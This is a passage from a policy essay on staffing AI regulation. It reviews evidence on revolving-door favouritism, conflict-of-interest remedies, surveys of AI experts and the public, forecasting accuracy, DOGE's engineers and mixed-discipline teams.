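### Patent examiners

Industry influence is easier to measure well in other fields, because officials there make many similar decisions that researchers can compare. Patent examiners are especially relevant to the question of technical training because they normally need a degree in science or engineering.

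Suppose an examiner grants 70% of the applications from a firm that later hires the examiner, and 60% of those from other firms. The gap may exist because the firm submits better applications. If other examiners grant 65% of that firm's applications and 60% of everyone else's, better applications would explain five of the ten percentage points, and the other five would be a sign of favouritism.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found from US Patent and Trademark Office records that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, which suggests that examiners were trying to improve their job prospects and not just helping people they knew. The effect was strongest when firms were hiring. The leniency also lowered the quality of the patents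 issued, as measured by how often later patents cited them.

Examiners' technical training evidently did not prevent the favouritism, and may have contributed to it by making them attractive hires for the firms. Untrained examiners would have had fewer job offers, but would have been much worse at judging inventions.

### Financial regulators

Studies of American financial regulators have found signs of a different incentive, in which officials improve their job prospects by being tough. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 Securities and Exchange Commission trial lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. On the whole, those who later joined law firms that defend such cases had been more aggressive, for example in recovering money and naming chief executives as defendants. But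 among lawyers based in Washington, the researchers found some evidence of leniency.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used published CVs to track people who moved between banks and their regulators. More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, they would probably hire more regulators when enforcement was weak. The researchers suggest that strict enforcement makes knowledge of the rules more valuable to banks. Regulators also left in greater numbers during booms, as Bond and Glode's model predicts, and more educated regulators stayed for less time. But the study compared staff movements with enforcement across states, so it can't rule out favours by individual regulators.

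If companies hire people for their knowledge of the rules, officials have a reason to make the rules complicated. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be highly sought after. A trained official could therefore benefit personally from writing a strict rule that few others understand, and it would not look like a favour to industry.

The different results may come from how visible the work is. A trial lawyer argues in open court, where future employers can see who is good at it. An examiner who grants a weak patent attracts little attention, and the applicant has no reason to complain. AI officials do both kinds of work. A specialist who privately reads a company's safety report and decides whether to ask more questions is much like a patent examiner. A tester who finds a jailbreak that the company then has to fix can gain a reputation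 for skill, as a trial lawyer can. Publishing test results would strengthen the incentive to show skill, so the American decision to stop publishing some evaluations may have weakened it.

The AI labour market could make favouritism worse. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an official who wants to please possible employers has a reason to be lenient towards all of them. Keeping a former Anthropic employee out of decisions about Anthropic would not remove that incentive. These studies concern officials who leave for industry, so they don't show whether officials who come from industry favour their old employers.

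### Which remedies have evidence behind them

US law bars federal officials from working on particular matters that affect their own finances. After they leave, it permanently bars them from representing a new employer before the government on specific cases or contracts they handled. Senior officials must usually also observe a cooling-off period of at least a year before lobbying their old agency. Most officials can still take a company job immediately and advise their new colleagues in private. The permanent ban generally does not cover rules that apply to a whole industry, so someone who drafted an AI rule could eventually lobby the government about it.

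The rules also depend on enforcement. *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office could not verify that all staff of the Department of Government Efficiency had completed the required steps to avoid conflicts of interest. According to *The revolving door for tech officials at Trump's DHS* (Wilkinson, 2026), government experts thought technology leaders at the Department of Homeland Security had come close to ethical and legal limits through their ties to contractors. An expert told Wei and colleagues that ethics offices often know too little about the AI industry to review conflicts properly.

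Stricter revolving-door rules can reduce expertise in government. *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) compared American states with and without such laws. Commissioners in states with the laws were less likely to take private jobs afterwards, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. The states may have differed in other ways. The independence rule for the EU's scientific panel similarly limits the expertise available to it.

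Requiring officials to disclose their ties is cheaper and excludes nobody, but it may not help the people who rely on their advice. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants guessed how much money was in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and participants did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A minister who learns that an adviser used to work for an AI company would also struggle to decide how much to discount the advice. Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews also doubted that transparency rules would be enough.

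The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that federal pay for AI jobs is uncompetitive and should rise. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) supports part of this case. It reports a trial in Mexico in which advertising public jobs at a higher salary attracted more able applicants, but the trial did not test whether better-paid officials resist industry influence. AI companies would probably still pay more, so some officials would still have a reason to please future employers. The institute also proposes a reserve of technologists who would help the government without interrupting their private careers. This would bring in more AI expertise but also more conflicts of interest, since members would keep their links to companies.

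**Public funding of research.** University researchers often need AI companies' money or computing power, which can affect what they study. Wei and colleagues recommend public computing facilities and non-industry funding. The best evidence that funding matters is from medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) found that manufacturers' own studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies. Publicly funded research would give officials another source of facts, but nobody has tested whether it changes the rules they write.

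**Independent testing.** The strongest evidence for any remedy comes from a trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned some factories to a system that chose their auditors at random, paid those auditors from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

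The auditors had the necessary technical skills under both systems, but they reported more honestly when they no longer depended on the factory for work. The draft Great American AI Act would license auditors of AI models, but licensed auditors would still have an incentive to report favourably if developers could choose and pay them. AI audits would also be harder to check. An inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but repeating a safety test requires access to the same version of the model, and experts do not yet agree on which tests to use.

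## What AI experts disagree about, and what their training leaves out

Even AI experts with no ties to industry disagree about how dangerous AI is and what governments should do about it, so a government that hires one can't predict from the person's training alone what advice they will give. Surveys of AI experts, officials and the public give some idea of which way technical training might push policy, but they can't show whether the training changed people's views or people who already held those views were more likely to get the training.

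### Researchers and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States and 5,410 American adults, conducted between August and October 2024.

| View | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
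| Very worried about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Very worried about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Very worried about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | about 60% |
| Little or no confidence that companies will use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The experts were much more optimistic about AI than the public but almost as worried about weak regulation. If they wrote the rules, the biggest change might be in which problems the rules covered, with less attention to lost jobs. But not all of these experts had technical training. The researchers recruited people who had spoken or published at any of 21 conferences, some of which covered policy, social science or ethics.

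*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey with a more technical sample. It analysed answers collected in mid-2024 from 4,260 people around the world who had published AI papers. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a separate survey. Yet both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. The analysed answers came from about 4% of the people invited, who may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

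Only 3% of these authors named a risk to human survival when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention such risks get in the media and in policy. But they counted worries about controlling AI (4%) and about humans losing power to it (1%) separately, and including those would raise the share to as much as 8%. People can also take a danger seriously without ranking it first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Advisers could truthfully tell a minister either that few researchers worry most about extinction or that a large share consider it a real possibility.

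O'Donovan and colleagues' results also bear on the sociological claim that technical training makes people care less about matters such as consent and explanations. AI researchers were less concerned than the British public about whether an AI system could explain its decisions, which fits the claim. But they cared about consent as much as the public did. About 46% of the researchers said companies should need explicit permission to train models on people's text and images, compared with 37% of the public, mostly because a quarter of the public had no opinion. Among people with an opinion, about half of each group wanted a permission rule.

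AI researchers may also be more cautious than the public about regulating early. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked both groups about AI that might have feelings or experiences. On a scale from −2 to 2, average support for government regulation now was 0.81 among the public and −0.09, or nearly neutral, among researchers. Both groups wanted developers to adopt safeguards.

Opinions may have changed since 2024, because AI has advanced so much. In a survey reported in November 2026, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). A month earlier, 64% of Americans had told pollsters that AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

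### Officials before and after ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on officials comes from American local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and the share of officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

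Few of these officials can have taken technical training in that year, so their views changed for other reasons, probably including news coverage and their own experience with chatbots. An 18-point change is large enough to hide the effect of a modest training programme. If researchers surveyed officials before and after a course without a comparison group, they could easily credit the course with a change that would have happened anyway.

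Of the officials, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. That suggests demand for training, but 57% of them also thought it unlikely that they would have to make such decisions in the next few years, so some might never use what a course taught them.

Officials differed by party more over the policies they wanted than over the effects they expected AI to have, so knowing more about those effects might leave much of the disagreement in place. State legislators are also divided by party over which level of government should act, a constitutional question that no technical course can settle. In a March 2026 poll of 40 Ohio legislators, 73% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans wanted federal regulation, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). The percentages imply that about 15 Democrats and 25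 Republicans answered. Among congressional aides, who draft much of the federal legislation, 57% supported a mixture of federal and state rules, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026).

### Whether people who know more about AI want more rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People who knew more about AI were more likely to want it regulated, as were people who saw it as a high risk.

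Other research appears to conflict with this finding. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Said and colleagues that people who know more about AI tend to underestimate its risks. Both findings could be true. Lundgren and Tallberg compare people who see the same level of risk but know different amounts about AI. If knowledge also makes AI seem less risky, it would reduce support for regulation in a way their comparison leaves out. The overall effect of knowledge on support could then be smaller than the one they report, or even negative.

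Neither result shows what would happen if a government taught its officials about AI. People who are already interested in politics may read more about AI and also favour regulation. A member of the public who knows a lot about chatbots is also very different from an engineer who has built one.

### Experts who would give opposite advice

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had hardly changed its predictions. Its timelines were slightly shorter, and its forecasters were somewhat more confident in them. Twelve weeks later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Before that, even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50%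 chance of arriving before 2029. They say they changed their minds mainly because of an estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, largely thanks to AI. METR, which made the estimate, would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

On the same day, the computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published a very different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They also think AI will transform society, but expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They therefore want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, and they treat work on controlling AI systems as only one of many defences.

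The researcher Ege Erdil expects the most dramatic changes later than the AI Futures Project does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for the full automation of work was 2040. Automating all work is a much bigger milestone than automating AI research, so the gap between 2027 and 2040 overstates the disagreement, but the disagreement still matters to a government deciding how quickly to act.

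Suppose a minister asks for advice on a law that would take two years to come into force. An adviser who agrees with the AI Futures Project would probably say that the law will come too late and that the minister needs emergency powers over AI companies now. One who agrees with Kapoor and colleagues might put the same political effort into helping hospitals, courts and power networks cope with AI-related failures. One who shares Erdil's expectations might accept the two-year delay and plan to revise the law several times. All three could have excellent technical qualifications, so which expert the minister chooses could affect the policy more than whether the minister hires one at all.

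Some of these differences vary with experts' gender and where they work, which a government could notice when hiring. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, 60% of university experts had little or no confidence that companies would use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts in the private sector. Among all the experts, 63% of men expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of women. An agency that recruited mostly men from AI companies would probably hear more optimistic advice than one that recruited women from universities, even if both groups had the same technical skills.

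Experts agree more about government's ability to cope with AI. McClain and colleagues found that 53% of AI experts had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively. Foreign policy experts are pessimistic too. When CFR, an American think tank, surveyed 350 of them, only 5% expected bodies such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI.

### Whether technical skill helps people predict social effects

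Building AI may be poor preparation for predicting how people will use it, as missile science was for predicting how Chinese families would behave. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political scientist Philip Tetlock analyzed about 82,000 forecasts by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, often did better than the experts. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields. Forecasters who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds predicted better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

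Tetlock's experts were not engineers, but the answers AI researchers gave to Grace and colleagues raise doubts about whether they are any better at predicting AI. Some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but the change in wording moved the forecast by almost 70 years.

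In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of 80 experts, including AI specialists, with those of 89 "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records of predicting world events. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.38%. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely reduced the disagreement.

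Nobody can check those forecasts yet, but some of the shorter-term ones can now be checked. The experts had given AI about a 9% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters about 2%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts were closer. Across the short-term questions on all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Specialist knowledge seems to have helped in forecasting AI's capabilities, but there is less evidence that it helped with other questions.

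The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* suggests why expert forecasts of catastrophe differ so much. Experts in the study thought rapid AI progress would make a deadly AI catastrophe about five times as likely as slow progress would. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed 10% of the world's population. A historian of disasters or an experienced regulator may be better able to answer that political question than a machine-learning researcher.

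### Deferring to technologists or to companies

In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023) argues that the US government has relied too much on technologists. Mittelsteadt is a computer scientist at the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets. By Mittelsteadt's count, 22 of the 26 members of the National AI Advisory Committee were technologists, computer science academics or Silicon Valley executives, and every member of the National Security Commission on AI was a computer scientist, a Silicon Valley insider or an official from a technical agency.

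These categories are much broader than technical training. Safra Catz, who served on the commission while running the software company Oracle, studied business and law. Counting only people with technical degrees or technical work experience would give lower figures, and some of what Mittelsteadt calls deference to technologists is deference to business leaders. The bodies also mostly gave advice rather than making decisions. By 2026, people from finance, law and politics were making the government's main AI decisions, so the problem Mittelsteadt described in 2023 had at least partly reversed.

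Mittelsteadt's best example is a task force that Congress set up to plan a national AI research resource, which would give academics access to computing power and data. Congress required the task force's 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page report described in detail how to run the resource but had only two paragraphs on the problem the resource was meant to solve. Whether the cost of computing keeps researchers and small companies out of AI is largely a question for economists. Mittelsteadt thinks the cost usually does not keep them out. That is open to dispute, but the task force should have examined the question either way.

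Officials without technical knowledge may defer to companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports on a survey of 111 national security practitioners, several of whom worried that policymakers could not tell hype from technical reality. The same institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* quotes one who warned that this could make policymakers "overly reliant on industry claims". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, supported the survey. The responses are also opinions about what might happen, so they are weaker evidence than a record of actual decisions.

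The two arguments are compatible, because the task force needed someone to question its assumptions about the market, while an official reading a company's safety tests needs someone who can question the tests. Ted Lieu, a member of Congress with a computer science degree, wants a new agency with "tech-savvy personnel" because he thinks legislators know too little to set the rules themselves. His technical training seems to have made him more willing to delegate. Mittelsteadt would add economists, lawyers and people who know the affected industries, and suggests rewarding ordinary officials who spend several years learning about a technology.

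### Engineers with authority at DOGE

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led for its first four months in 2025, gave software engineers far more power than AI specialists in government usually have. They used that power to change how agencies worked, not to regulate AI, but the example is still useful because many of them had strong technical skills and little knowledge of the agencies.

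An engineer can count an agency's records correctly and still misinterpret them without knowing what a missing date means. In February 2025, Musk published figures showing millions of people over 100 in Social Security's database and suggested that this might reveal enormous fraud. The agency's inspector general had already explained in 2023 that the records lacked death dates for about 19 million people born in 1920 or earlier, and that almost none of them were receiving payments.

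Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that DOGE also drove out people who had the missing knowledge. The administration closed 18F, a team of technologists who had spent years helping agencies improve their services. Many AI specialists were easy to dismiss because they had joined the government recently and were still on probation. Staff who might have welcomed AI came to see it as a threat to their jobs. Courts found that DOGE staff had obtained private data without showing a legitimate need for it.

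DOGE's supporters saw agencies' long experience as part of the problem. They argued that officials had protected outdated systems and wasteful contracts for decades, and that only outsiders with the president's backing could move quickly enough to change them. They point to billions of dollars in claimed savings and to projects such as replacing paper retirement applications with an online system. Journalists found large errors in the published savings, and the government had started work on the retirement system before DOGE existed. Musk called the effort only "somewhat successful". But Brookings agrees that DOGE identified some real problems, including poor recruitment and data that agencies could not share, and says it showed that faster data sharing was possible.

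Both 18F and DOGE employed technologists, so technical training can't explain the difference between them. 18F's staff worked with agencies and learned how they operated, while DOGE's were ordered to make cuts quickly. An AI regulator that hired brilliant engineers could make mistakes like DOGE's if it gave them authority before they understood the law, the records and the people affected.

### The democratic objection

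Some critics object to technocracy even when the experts are right about the facts. An AI rule decides who bears a risk and who gets a benefit, and in a democracy the people affected should have a say. They can vote out a legislator but not a technical adviser. Technocratic capture is hard to detect because members of a small expert group may regard their shared priorities as common sense.

The experts in McClain and colleagues' survey worried less than the public about jobs and about AI weakening human relationships (37% against 57% for relationships). A rule based only on experts' priorities could neglect both concerns. O'Donovan and colleagues' sample was 81% male, so recruiting from AI research without trying to broaden the pool would give some groups much more influence than others.

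Lundgren and Tallberg studied public priorities by asking people to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Respondents with high incomes, a good education and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly but government control more strongly. Officials usually resemble this group more than they do the public. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to companies, is the least consistent with what the public wants.

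Officials still have reasons not to simply follow opinion polls. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. If the experts are right, a government that followed public expectations would do too little to help drivers prepare. The public can also judge aims better than it can judge technical methods. Someone who wants to put safety first may have no view on whether a compute threshold would achieve it.

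Americans seem to want experts involved. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people most trusted independent experts, from outside both government and the AI industry, to regulate AI. But experts outside government are even harder for voters to remove than those inside it. One answer is for elected officials to choose and publish the aim, for experts to say publicly what each option would do, and for the officials to make the final choice. This division of work is imperfect because experts' own priorities can influence which options they examine.

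### Whether mixed teams decide better

A team that combines engineers with lawyers, economists and people from affected groups should notice more kinds of problems. Research on work teams modestly supports this. *Getting Specific about Demographic Diversity Variable and Team Performance Relationships* (Bell and colleagues, 2011) pooled many earlier studies and found that teams whose members had different professional backgrounds performed slightly better on average, including on creative work. Most of these teams worked for companies, and better organisations may have been more likely to create mixed teams.

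Forecasting experiments avoid that problem by assigning people at random. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that people forecast world events more accurately in teams than alone, and that a short course on reasoning about probability also helped. The teams did not deliberately combine professions, so the result is stronger evidence for discussion than for mixing disciplines. The effect of the course suggests that officials could benefit from training that contains no computer science.

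Adding another profession may achieve little if its members have no influence. The task force on the AI research resource had help from an economist and a non-technical policy specialist, whom the Biden administration had added to its staff. But Congress had reserved the leadership for technical experts, and the final report barely covered the economics. The 2022 forecasting tournament also shows that people with different expertise can talk for months without agreeing.

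No study appears to have tested whether teams of engineers and lawyers write better AI rules than teams from either profession alone. Researchers could give all three kinds of team the same draft rule and company safety report. They could also vary whether an engineer or a lawyer led the mixed teams, since a leader might overlook objections from the other profession.
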